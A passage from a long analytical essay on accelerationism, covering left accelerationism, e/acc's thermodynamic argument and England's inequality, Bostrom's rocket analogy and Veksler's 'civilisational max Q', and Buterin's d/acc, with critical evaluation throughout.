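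A basic income high enough to live on is difficult to introduce because workers would need a good deal of power to win it, and that power is what the income is supposed to give them. Srnicek admits in Salemy and colleagues that the conditions may not be right. He expects that a government acting now would adopt something like Milton Friedman's version, which replaces public services with cash and extends the market. He and Williams therefore want to change the culture first. They also reject the charge of technocracy, arguing that technocrats let experts adjust capitalism without questioning it.

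### Prometheanism

The philosophical side of left accelerationism is called Prometheanism, after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Srnicek defines it minimally as the claim that "we can intervene in and build a better world", which hardly anyone would dispute. In "Prometheanism and its Critics" (2014), Ray Brassier makes the bolder argument that there is no reason to assume a predetermined limit to what people can achieve or to how far they can transform themselves.

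Brassier's main opponent is the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who holds that human life depends on a balance between what we make and what we are given, such as birth and death, and that we destroy this balance if we treat everything given as something to be remade. Brassier doubts that anyone can say where the boundary between the made and the given lies. In 1790 a European might have counted smallpox among the things people have to bear, but ten years later doctors were vaccinating against it. Because discoveries move the boundary, it is a poor guide to what is essential. But Brassier's argument removes only one reason for refusing a change, and someone proposing to edit her children's genes would still have to show that it was wise.

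Negarestani applies a similar argument to the idea of the human. *Accelerationism Prometheanism Mythotechnesis* describes his essay "The Labour of the Inhuman" as an attack on a fixed image of the human that restricts thought and politics. He argues that being human means, above all, giving reasons and answering for their consequences. A man who declares that everyone has equal rights has committed himself to votes for women, even if he doesn't realise it, and may have to revise his picture of who counts as a full person. Negarestani thinks we can keep revising our picture of humanity through this kind of reasoning until we might no longer recognise ourselves in it.

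Xenofeminists apply this way of thinking to sex and gender. The 2015 manifesto of the collective Laboria Cuboniks ends with the line "If nature is unjust, change nature!" The group argues that people who suffer under supposedly natural roles have little to gain from defending nature, and should take hold of technologies such as hormones. Helen Hester, a member, points to the Del-Em, a suction device that American feminists assembled in 1971 from a jar, tubing and a syringe. Women could use it to end an early pregnancy at a time when most states banned abortion. Xenogothic's blog post *Cyberfeminist Beginnings, Cyberfeminist Ends* defends a link between xenofeminism and Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy*.

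*Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), by the philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim, objects that this rationalist wing also ends by discarding actual people. If nothing about humanity is fixed and reason is what matters, then bodies and needs seem to be only the form reason happens to take now, and a machine might carry it better. Furtherfield similarly complains that these thinkers treat everyday experience merely as a constraint to overcome.

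Negarestani could reply that revising a picture of humanity is different from getting rid of humans. People revise it by giving reasons to others who can object, and nobody can justify a policy to people by eliminating them. This reply separates him from Land, but it works only if pain and death count as reasons, and the absence of predetermined limits doesn't guarantee that. *The Missing Subject of Accelerationism* observes that the manifesto's idea of the human is somewhat at odds with these more extreme positions. The manifesto is less open to this objection because Srnicek and Williams want living people to work less and take it for granted that those people matter.

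### Can technology leave capital behind?

Land told the Guardian in 2017 that it is "a deep theoretical error" to think self-propelling technology can be separated from capitalism. In his introduction of the same year, he writes that the accelerating process "grows in order to grow". On his account, giving it another purpose stops the acceleration.

The workshop of self-reproducing machines shows what he means. Suppose its workers take it over and use half of each year's gain to shorten their hours. The stock then grows by 5% a year instead of 10%, and after fifty years it reaches about 1,150 machines instead of more than 11,700. The workers have more free time, but only about a tenth of the machines they would otherwise have had.

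Srnicek and Williams can accept all of this, and to that extent Land is objecting to something they don't propose. They never wanted technology to propel itself, and a society with a tenth of the machines may be a better place to live if its members chose what the machines are for. They would add that the pursuit of profit wastes much of the growth it produces.

His account of the Italian city states is harder for them to answer. A workshop that uses its gains for leisure may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals in trade and arms. Srnicek and Williams see part of the problem. Their manifesto calls for a "globalised post-capitalism", and Srnicek says that a post-work society must eventually be global. But he also says it has to begin somewhere, and the first country to try it would have to compete with every rival that had not. He hopes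 that success in one place would make it easier elsewhere, as happened with other social reforms. Those reforms did spread, but none of them required a country to give up the pursuit of profit.

Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* also lists timing among the project's weaknesses. Capitalists decide what gets built if the technology comes before the political change, and the left has to win without the technology if it comes afterwards. *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts the manifesto with the views of the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who thinks that acceleration only makes capital stronger. He recommends ironic detachment and therapy instead, which would do little for a cleaner on the night shift.

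### The left accelerationists and AI

AI has made full automation easier to imagine, but a few very large companies own most of the computing power behind it. Srnicek had argued before ChatGPT that computing power and skilled labour do more than data to secure those companies' position. His book *Silicon Empires* (2025) is about the fight among companies and states over the future of AI, so he is now writing more about who controls the technology than about how to free it. He had also become more careful about how much free time he expects machines to create. In *After Work* (2023), he and Hester point out that household appliances saved far less labour than people expected, partly because standards of cleanliness rose with them. Williams turned to the power of finance and technology companies in *Hegemony Now* (2022), written with Jeremy Gilbert.

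Some owners of the technology have also taken up the post-work ideal. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) discuss the enthusiasm of Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg for Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Banks was a socialist who imagined superintelligent machines running a society without money or compulsory work. Boucher and McAvan argue that the promise of such abundance helps these men excuse the disruption they cause now. Left accelerationists want much the same abundance, but they think people will get it only by taking control of the machines from such owners.

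## The effective accelerationist case: growth as a law of physics

Effective accelerationists also expect machines to bring abundance, but they would leave the machines with their owners and rely on competition. Many people in the technology industry already believed in free markets and new inventions. The founders of e/acc added the claim that the laws of thermodynamics favour the growth of life, intelligence and capitalism, and that people ought to promote this growth.

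### From a joke to a manifesto

The movement began among a few pseudonymous Twitter users, including Beff Jezos and bayeslord. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, bayeslord remembers five or ten people, sometimes 20, talking at three or four in the morning. Jezos says they bonded over mocking AI safety researchers and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry that AI could destroy humanity. The name "effective accelerationism" made fun of "effective altruism", and Jezos thinks a user called Zesty came up with it. He announced the movement in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several people replied asking what it was.

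In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon says in the transcript that the heat death of the universe, the distant time when no usable energy will remain, can make everything seem pointless, and that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence pulled him out of nihilism. That may be why a movement about software and regulation includes a theory of the cosmos. bayeslord had a more political worry. He thought a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", recommended world government and constant surveillance, and he feared that powerful people were starting to agree. Bostrom argues only that such measures might be needed if some future invention made mass destruction easy, and he also discusses their dangers.

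Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm a16z, brought e/acc a much larger audience. In the same conversation, he said that stagnation since the 1970s had deprived people of gains in welfare and turned politics into a fight over fixed resources. He wanted to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible", and asked whether that was e/acc. Verdon replied, "Nailed it", although Andreessen hadn't mentioned thermodynamics.

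Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. 404 Media placed it at the extreme end of e/acc, and noted that he had the label in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. He writes in the manifesto that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder.

It is hard to say how many people hold e/acc's views in 2026, since anyone can add the label to a profile. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the entrepreneur Mark Pincus invoked the movement by name, and several investors looked forward to lighter regulation. On 1 January 2026 a16z reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) discussion of the manifesto, recorded when the manifesto came out, so the firm evidently still likes it. Fewer people seem to accept the movement's claims about physics. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation,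 a think tank, doubts that many adherents believe the whole theory and suggests that most just expect AI to be a useful tool.

### The argument from thermodynamics

The theory comes from Beff Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a list of points published on 10 July. It relies on two terms from physics. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in petrol. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy and matter have spread out. An engine that burns petrol dissipates free energy, which means that it turns it into heat too spread out to do further work, and this raises entropy. With these terms, the argument has three steps:

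1. Matter with a supply of free energy tends to take forms that capture and dissipate more of it.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are such forms.
3. People should therefore serve the growth of energy use and intelligence.

A plant captures some of the sunlight that would otherwise only warm bare rock and uses it to make more plants. An animal can find and eat the plants. People can work out that coal burns, and an oil company can reach an oil field beneath the seabed that no individual could reach alone. Verdon and bayeslord call this process "dissipative adaptation" and describe their aim as following the "will of the universe".

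Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. The philosopher Émile Torres explains in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that a Type I civilisation uses all the energy on its planet, a Type II all the energy of its star, and a Type III all the energy of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later set the three types at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at roughly 0.73 on Sagan's version of the scale. If energy use grew by 2% a year, we would reach Type I in about 310 years and Type II about 1,160 years later.

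### England's inequality

Much of the theory's scientific prestige comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who was then at MIT. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, worked out the least heat that something can give off while making a copy of itself. The version he published in 2013 says that

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one reverts to the exact ingredients it came from. Δs is the total entropy produced in making one copy, counting both the heat released into the surroundings and the entropy change inside the system. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm.

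Molecular processes can in principle run backwards. A bacterium could turn back into the broth it ate, but nobody will ever see it happen. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely its reverse. So if copying happens much more often than its reverse, each copy must produce at least a certain amount of entropy. Suppose a replicator copies itself once an hour and reverts to its ingredients once in 1,000 hours. The inequality then requires each copy to produce at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9, units of entropy. A replicator that copies itself ten times as fast but reverts at the same rate must produce at least 9.2 units per copy.

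That is a minimum, and a replicator can produce any amount above it. Producing more entropy doesn't make something a better replicator. A kettle produces far more than a bacterium does but doesn't replicate. David Ruelle, a mathematical physicist, considered England's physics serious and rederived the underlying relation by another route. But in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015) summarises one consequence by saying that a replicator which dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". The extra heat can also be waste that contributes nothing to growth.

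England's own examples emphasize how little heat a replicator can release. An RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that copies it releases about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the minimum rises to 16, which is more than the reaction can supply, so DNA could not copy itself that fast in the same way. England also calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat, which he found remarkable because it wastes so little.

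The inequality may not limit real replicators in the way people usually suppose. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extends it from one replicator to a population of n and finds that the minimum entropy per copy becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n. In the example above, the minimum would rise from 6.9 for a single replicator to about 20.7 in a population of a million, and it would keep rising without limit as the population grew. Making one more copy produces only a finite amount of entropy, so no replicator can both grow and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per head. Real organisms usually decay into something else; a dead bacterium, for example, breaks down into waste. Kolchinsky argues that growth and decay are then separate processes, and that no universal law connects their rates with dissipation.

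Verdon and bayeslord could accept all this, because they rely mainly on a later idea of England's. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces their claim to his paper "Statistical Physics of Adaptation". The idea is that outside energy can push matter into a new arrangement. If the matter then loses that energy as heat, it is unlikely to go back, so arrangements that were good at absorbing and dissipating energy may accumulate.

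This can happen, but it isn't a general rule for driven matter. Sand on a vibrating metal plate, for example, gathers along the lines where the plate moves least. Torres calls England's theory highly speculative and complains that Verdon writes as if it were established. Verdon and bayeslord, not England, extended the theory to companies and markets, mostly by analogy.

### From tendency to duty

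Even if dissipative adaptation works exactly as Verdon and bayeslord say, it doesn't follow that anyone should help it. Torres calls this inference a fallacy that any undergraduate philosophy student would recognise. In a comment under the *Notes*, a reader imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body go back into the soil. Most people would think he should treat her, even if he were right about the biology.

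The economics blogger Noah Smith draws a related distinction in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. Someone can think that technological progress is inevitable but that it will benefit people only if they choose the right policies.

Proponents can drop the claim that people have a duty to pursue growth and instead warn that societies that stop growing lose out to societies that don't, so anyone who wants their own society to last should favour growth. This is a much better argument, but it is about competition, and Land had already made a similar one about the Italian city states without using thermodynamics. It also shows only which societies would survive, not whether that outcome would be good. Gardeners, for example, remove weeds because the weeds would usually crowd out the lettuces.

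Hammond shares much of Verdon's outlook and describes a philosophical affinity for e/acc, but he objects that free energy can do useful work only if someone has a use for it. AIs might rearrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal, he writes, and we would still have to ask what it was for. Verdon might answer that he wouldn't want the crystal either, because once finished it would dissipate almost nothing. But a solar system full of electric heaters warming empty space would dissipate an enormous amount of energy, and hardly anybody would call it progress.

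England makes a similar point about his own subject. He writes that self-replication happens "relative to an observer", because atoms don't come labelled as bacteria and somebody has to decide what counts as a copy. Verdon and bayeslord don't say who decides what counts as useful. Early in the *Notes*, they say that the universe favours matter that converts free energy into entropy. Later, when they discuss the will of the universe, they say that civilisations convert free energy into "utility". Physicists can measure entropy, but thermodynamics has no quantity called utility, so the *Notes* introduce a value judgment without defending it.

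Greater intelligence also doesn't always mean greater dissipation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an electric kettle uses 2,000 or more, and a forest fire releases energy faster than either. A town that switches to LED bulbs gets the same light from a fraction of the electricity, but lowers its contribution to the Kardashev scale. Verdon could reply that people will use the saved electricity for something else, and that only intelligent beings can get energy from uranium, or eventually surround a star with collectors, whereas a fire soon burns out. He is probably right that a cleverer civilisation would use more energy in the long run. But it would do so because its members wanted things that took energy, and those wants would have to justify the energy use.

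### The argument from trial and error

The best argument for e/acc does not depend on England's work. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord argue that nobody can steer something as complicated as a civilisation from the top. They say regulators must work with simple models and incomplete information, which gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and a corrupt or mistaken person at the top affects everyone below. They think it is better to let many people try different things and copy what works. Andreessen says much the same on the a16z website, where he calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence" and cites Hayek's argument about knowledge.

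Verdon and bayeslord support this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. If three companies of equal size each grow by 10% a year, their industry keeps growing by 10% a year. If they grow by 0%, 10% and 20% instead, the industry also starts at 10%, but the fastest company makes up a larger share of it each year, and after 20 years the industry is growing by about 18%. A rule that made all three companies behave alike would have prevented this acceleration. Fisher's theorem is about inherited fitness in living populations, so it doesn't prove anything about companies, but the arithmetic is similar.

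Verdon's example is Covid. He says in the transcript that China had one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different ones and found a good balance sooner. The example is awkward because more than a million Americans died of the disease, and infected people could carry it from a lax state into a strict one. The experimenters were also state governments making rules, so the example supports letting places regulate differently more than it supports not regulating.

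Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. When a bad restaurant closes, other restaurants can learn from it. If one laboratory's mistake killed everyone, nobody would be left to copy the more careful laboratories. According to Truthdig, Verdon thinks the chance of such a catastrophe from advanced AI is "zero or near zero", and most accelerationists would rather have many competing AIs keep a dangerous one in check than let governments do it. Their case then depends on that low estimate of the risk, which cannot be derived from Fisher's or Hayek's work.

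### Prosperity or replacement

Andreessen wants more of everything, including people. Jones (2023) quotes him in Fortune as saying that the world's population could easily reach 50 billion, and then grow further as we settle other planets. "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", Andreessen writes. He values technology for what it does for human beings, so he would have no reason to speed it up if it did them more harm than good.

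Verdon and bayeslord are less attached to human beings, and write in the *Notes* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist, and both expect that intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars. They compare a preference for the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. This doesn't mean they want anyone to die, and Truthdig quotes Verdon and his colleagues as favouring "human flourishing". But when Verdon speaks of reducing existential risk, he means the risk to "life itself, as a whole", so he could count life as having survived if machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxy.

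Whether that would be a good outcome is a separate moral question, but the founders' one condition is that the future include consciousness. Verdon wants to spread "the light of consciousness", so he would presumably be disappointed by a galaxy of machines that felt nothing. The *Notes* dismiss this danger by saying that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, but don't explain why. If an unconscious machine could do the same work with less energy, competition would favour it. And if consciousness is what makes the future worth having, energy use matters only as a means to it.

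Andreessen and Verdon can campaign together as long as both expect AI to be safe for people. If a company were about to build a conscious and highly capable machine that would probably displace humanity, Andreessen would have good reason to stop it. Verdon would have to choose between opposing the machine and standing by what he wrote.

### What e/acc took from Land

A footnote in the *Notes* credits Land with viewing capitalism as a form of intelligence. Like Land, the *Notes* favors a "technocapital singularity" and opposes central control. It is also enthusiastic about an archipelago of small states that compete for members and capital, which is close to what Land admired in Yarvin. Andreessen also borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. Verdon has something like hyperstition too. He says in the diyhpl.us transcript that he designed e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of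 positivity", hoping that optimistic people would build better technology.

Verdon and bayeslord left out most of Land's philosophy. Land told the Spectator that acceleration isn't progress, whereas e/acc holds that it is. They also replaced Kant and Deleuze with thermodynamics, which changes the account of capitalism. Land now treats capitalism's escape as a kind of accident, but Verdon and bayeslord see capitalism as continuing something that began with the first bacteria. Their view makes it harder to explain why capitalism took so long to appear. Land has still expressed support for e/acc.

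Some older accelerationists are less friendly. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls the movement embarrassing because it has dropped the revolutionary feeling that accelerationism was meant to express, and notes that its leaders dislike being grouped with earlier accelerationists. The leaders may be right to draw that distinction. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a sympathiser, traces their interests to the extropians, an earlier group of mostly libertarian technology enthusiasts who used mailing lists to discuss nanotechnology, mind uploading and settling space. Andreessen's manifesto would probably have appealed more to the extropians than to the accelerationists at Warwick.

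## The rocket analogy: full thrust through a dangerous transition

Some people favour speed for the sake of safety. They think humanity can now destroy itself but can't yet protect itself, and that it should get through this period as quickly as possible. Nick Bostrom compared this predicament to a rocket's ascent, although he wasn't arguing for maximum speed.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) questions the idea that a society should look for a sustainable state and stay in it. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time before wind and weather destroy it, and it can coast in space for a very long time, but it cannot stay in midair for long. If it cuts its fuel use until it only just hovers, it stays up a little longer and then crashes. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape into space. Bostrom thinks humanity is in midair too, and needs a sustainable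 trajectory more than a sustainable state.

He says the rocket should keep up "enough thrust to escape Earth's gravitational field". This is a minimum, and he doesn't claim that more thrust is always better. He adds that the problem of minimising existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) "has no known solution", unlike the question of how fast a rocket should burn its fuel.

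The rest of the paper gives little support for maximum speed. Bostrom writes that humanity needs more technology, insight and coordination, but that the shortest path to them may not be the best. Some inventions might doom any civilisation that made them before it had learned to coordinate. He also calls a delay of several million years "brief", because he cares mostly about how well humanity uses the resources it eventually reaches.

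### From enough thrust to full thrust

Several better-known authors hold parts of the stronger view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". The phrase doesn't specify how fast anyone should go. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation sums up the choice e/acc offers as "expand or die", since e/acc's founders think freezing technology would guarantee collapse. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster economic growth can shorten a "time of perils", in which a society can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

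Bostrom has also moved closer to the argument for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He considers only people who are already alive, which largely explains why years of delay matter so much here when millions of years hardly mattered in his 2013 work.

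The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits only half of Bostrom's advice, because he also recommends slowing down at the most dangerous moment, as a captain does when docking.

David Veksler argues for maximum speed through the transition in his essay *The Narrow Window* (April 2026). The essay has little standing because Veksler published it himself and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against work that a language model has written, edited or helped to write. But it sets out the whole argument, including the rocket analogy, so it is worth checking.

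Veksler starts with three windows of opportunity that he thinks are closing. The universe is making fewer stars like the Sun, which he considers the best hosts for complex life. The Earth will probably be habitable for another billion years or so, after which a brighter Sun will boil the oceans. The third window is the chance to industrialise. Britain did so with coal that people could reach using hand tools, and nearly all the easy coal, oil and ore is gone. If civilisation collapsed, the survivors might know how to make a microchip, but they couldn't purify the silicon without the industry that chips make possible.

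Veksler then describes four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, dependence on resources that will run out, institutions that lag behind technology, and artificial minds that nobody yet knows how to align with human interests. He thinks they all come from the same level of capability and make one another worse. A farming society can't have an AI-coordinated nuclear war because it has neither nuclear weapons nor AI. A civilisation with well-aligned superintelligence and colonies on other planets might also be safe from one. We are in between, at what he calls civilisational max Q, named for the moment in a launch when air pressure on the rocket is greatest. He is 60% confident in this part of the theory.

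His proposal is more selective than the rocket analogy suggests. He wants to speed up clean energy, off-world settlement, aligned superintelligence, advanced manufacturing and institutions that can keep up. He would slow or redirect deceptive AI, weapons that are easier to make, unrestricted biotechnology and surveillance without constitutional limits. He admits he can't say which list the training of the most advanced AI models belongs on, and that people could abuse the scheme by declaring their favourite technology protective. His proposal is much closer to differential development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, than to accelerating everything.

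### What the argument has to assume

Anyone who wants full thrust across the board needs something like the following premises:

1. Humanity cannot stay in its present condition.
2. A much safer condition lies ahead.
3. The danger adds up for as long as the passage lasts.
4. Going faster adds little danger of its own.
5. Humanity cannot go back.

If all five are true, the fastest route is probably the safest. Most people who call for caution could accept that the present condition can't last forever, and many also hope for a safer one. They mainly doubt that speed itself is harmless.

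Veksler's first two windows give almost no reason to think humanity is short of time. If the Earth has a billion habitable years left, a century's delay uses one ten-millionth of them. The third window is more pressing, since he imagines civilisation staying at about its present level for two or three centuries until it no longer has the resources to build a new energy system. But a ten-year pause would use only 3 to 5% of that time. He could answer that a pause might last longer than planned, but that would be an objection only to long pauses.

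If the argument about coal and silicon is right and survivors couldn't rebuild an industrial society, a crash would do more lasting harm. That is a good reason not to coast until the resources run out, but it is an equally good reason not to take a gamble that could bring civilisation down next year. Veksler seems to recognise the second point, because he says that people who worry about existential risk understate their case.

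### What thrust does to a rocket

The best physical argument for thrust is gravity loss, the speed a climbing rocket loses to gravity while its engines burn. Suppose a rocket carries enough fuel to gain 3,000 metres per second in empty space, and burns it while flying straight up. Gravity reduces that gain by about 9.8 metres per second for every second of the burn. If the rocket burns its fuel in 100 seconds, it loses 980 and ends up at 2,020 metres per second. If it takes 200 seconds, it reaches only 1,040. If it takes about 306 seconds, it gains no speed, because all its thrust goes into holding it up, as in Bostrom's example of a hovering rocket.

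Launchers usually lose between one and two kilometres per second to gravity, out of the nine or more they need to reach orbit. This loss supports the premise that spending longer in a transition does harm, and it shows why a rocket can't stay partway up. But a rocket that climbs too slowly wastes fuel and falls short of orbit, whereas people who fear a long transition mostly worry about a catastrophe along the way.

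Air resistance gives a reason to hold back. Engineers measure the pressure of the oncoming air on a rocket by its dynamic pressure,

q = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the rocket's speed. A rocket starts slowly in thick air and ends up fast in almost no air, so the pressure peaks somewhere in the middle. Take rough figures for a large launcher. One kilometre up, at 100 metres per second, the dynamic pressure is about 5.6 kilopascals. At 12 kilometres the air is less than a third as dense, but the rocket is doing 450 metres per second and the pressure has risen to about 31 kilopascals. At 30 kilometres and 1,200 metres per second it is back down to 13. The peak is max Q.

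The Space Shuttle reduced its acceleration as it approached max Q. It cut its main engines to 65–72% of their rated thrust for about half a minute, and its designers shaped the fuel in the solid boosters so that their thrust dropped at around the same time. Veksler gives the figures for the main engines, but later in the essay he says launchers throttle by single-digit percentages.

On the same path through the air, a slower rocket has both a lower peak stress and a lower total. He is therefore wrong to think that throttling down leaves the stress as high as before and increases the total by making it last longer. Suppose the launcher throttles down early enough to pass 12 kilometres at 400 metres per second instead of 450. The pressure falls from 31 to 25 kilopascals, which matters because peak pressure is usually what breaks an airframe. The rocket takes 2.5 seconds to climb the next kilometre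 instead of 2.2, but pressure multiplied by time still falls by about a ninth. This is because pressure depends on the square of the speed, while the time for each kilometre rises only in proportion as the speed drops.

Max Q therefore weakens the premise that speed adds little danger of its own. How closely a civilisation resembles a rocket in this respect depends on how quickly its risks rise with its speed, which we cannot learn from aerodynamics. If doubling the speed of progress also doubled the danger each year, a fast transition would be no safer than a slow one.

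Veksler is right that engineers don't design rockets to linger in dense air, but they do throttle down briefly before throttling up again. This is quite like Bostrom's 2026 advice to go fast and then pause briefly at the dangerous point. It requires knowing where that point is, which engineers can work out in advance because they know how air thins with height. There is no comparable data for AI or biotechnology, and a government that slowed down too early might use up public patience before the danger arrived.

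Rockets also limit thrust to avoid accelerating too hard. As Raley and Samolsky recount, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was inspired by Jules Verne's novel about three men whom a giant cannon fires at the Moon. Tsiolkovsky realised that the sudden acceleration would kill them, so he turned to rockets that accelerate in stages. The Shuttle throttled down again near the end of its climb, where there was hardly any air, to keep its acceleration below about three times gravity. A society might likewise survive a change spread over fifty years that would wreck it if it happened in five. If machines took over most jobs within five years, for example, workers would have much less time to retrain and governments less time to replace the lost wages.

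### Thrust, fuel, guidance and orbit

Some parts of the rocket are hard to match to parts of a civilisation. Thrust presumably stands for the pace of technological progress, but a rocket's engines all push the same vehicle along one path, while a society can speed up vaccine research and hold back research on more contagious viruses. Because a rocket has essentially one throttle, the analogy suggests that slowing one technology means slowing them all, which Veksler's own two lists show he doesn't believe.

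The comparison to fuel fits part of his argument better. Coal, oil and rich ores do run out, and a society that burned them without building anything to replace them would be like a rocket using its fuel to hover. But knowledge doesn't run out when people use it. A laboratory that waits a year to release a model still knows how to build it, and may know more about how to make it safe. The delay can lead to deaths and financial losses, and a rival may overtake the laboratory, but waiting doesn't use up anything in the laboratory the way hovering uses up propellant.

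The premise that humanity can't go back is also less decisive than the analogy suggests, because people can stop one activity while the rest of society carries on. A rocket in midair can't simply stop and return to the pad, and we probably couldn't return to farming villages, at least without billions of deaths. But in 1987 governments agreed to phase down the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nobody had to give up refrigerators. AI may be harder to restrain, because it is worth far more and states fear falling behind, but that is a claim about competition that the rocket analogy doesn't support.

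In the analogy, guidance would have to stand for the laws, institutions and technical methods that decide where progress goes. If a rocket is pointed the wrong way, more thrust takes it off course faster. The first Ariane 5, launched in 1996, used guidance software from the slower Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed more quickly, and one number became too large for the software to store. The guidance system failed about 37 seconds after ignition, the rocket swerved, and the air tore it apart. Veksler lists slow institutions among the dangers of the transition, so he ought to worry about poor guidance. Speeding up the institutions would help, but a parliament usually needs months to pass a law, however fast the industry it regulates is moving.

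Orbit is the hardest part of the analogy to interpret. A rocket reaches thinner air by climbing, so it will get past max Q if it holds together. No comparable law makes danger decline as technology advances. Fusion power would ease some conflicts over energy, while better biotechnology might let more people create a new plague. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom expects the risk to fall once humanity approaches the limits of what technology can do, partly because there will be fewer dangerous inventions left to discover. He also warns that humanity could reach that point in a permanently flawed way, for instance if unconscious machines replaced people, which would be like a rocket reaching orbit with its crew dead.

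Veksler suggests that civilisation reaches orbit, and is safe, once it has spread to about a million independent star systems, although he would accept any number from ten thousand to a hundred million. At the density of stars near the Sun, a million systems fill a sphere more than 400 light years in radius. Even ships travelling at nearly the speed of light would need over four centuries to reach its edge. He thinks the worst pressure would ease much sooner, once the protective technologies arrived, so speed could still matter in the next few decades. But by his own definition, hurrying now could not shorten most of the voyage, and spending a decade fixing the guidance would add very little to it.

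## The case for slowing down or choosing what to speed up

Veksler would speed up some technologies and hold others back, which puts him close to many of accelerationism's opponents. Hardly any of them want to slow all technology. Some only want protective inventions to arrive before dangerous ones. Others would slow the most advanced AI for a few years or a decade, and the strictest would ban building superintelligence until people understand it far better.

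### Defence first

Bostrom proposed differential development in 2002. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, based an alternative to e/acc on it in November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. In "My techno-optimism", Buterin agreed that technology has done people enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he wanted to accelerate defensive technology in particular, and called his view d/acc, or defensive acceleration.

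Buterin's argument rests on the balance between attack and defence, or how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it. When attack is easy, frightened people tend to accept a powerful state that watches everyone, but they can manage with less state power when defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and, he thinks, helped it to govern itself locally. The founders of e/acc also fear central control, so they have reason to like this part of his argument.

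An epidemic shows how the balance can shift. Suppose each person who catches a new virus passes it to three others, mostly by sharing indoor air. If 100 people have it at first, the fifth round of infection adds 24,300 cases. If filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps prevented 70% of infections, each person would infect 0.9 others on average. The fifth round would then add 59 cases, and the outbreak would end after about 1,000 in all. Filters work even against unidentified viruses, and they can't be used to make a plague. A vaccine is easier to defeat. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work that made it deadly even to vaccinated mice.

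Markets probably won't supply enough of this kind of defence. A landlord who cleans the air in his building pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people his tenants would have infected elsewhere. Verdon and bayeslord would object that no committee can tell in advance which inventions are defensive. That is a serious objection to bans, but a weak one to grants, because a foundation that pays for useless filters loses some money without stopping anyone from trying something else.

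Nielsen raises the harder problem of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether a discovery is one of these can depend on what people built first, just as a missile shield matters more if it arrives before the missiles. But some recipes may have no defence, and the only protection against those is to avoid the research that leads to them. Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" among techniques. Von Neumann overstated this, since some technologies, such as air filters, are fairly reliably harmless. But an AI that finds flaws in software helps thieves as well as programmers.

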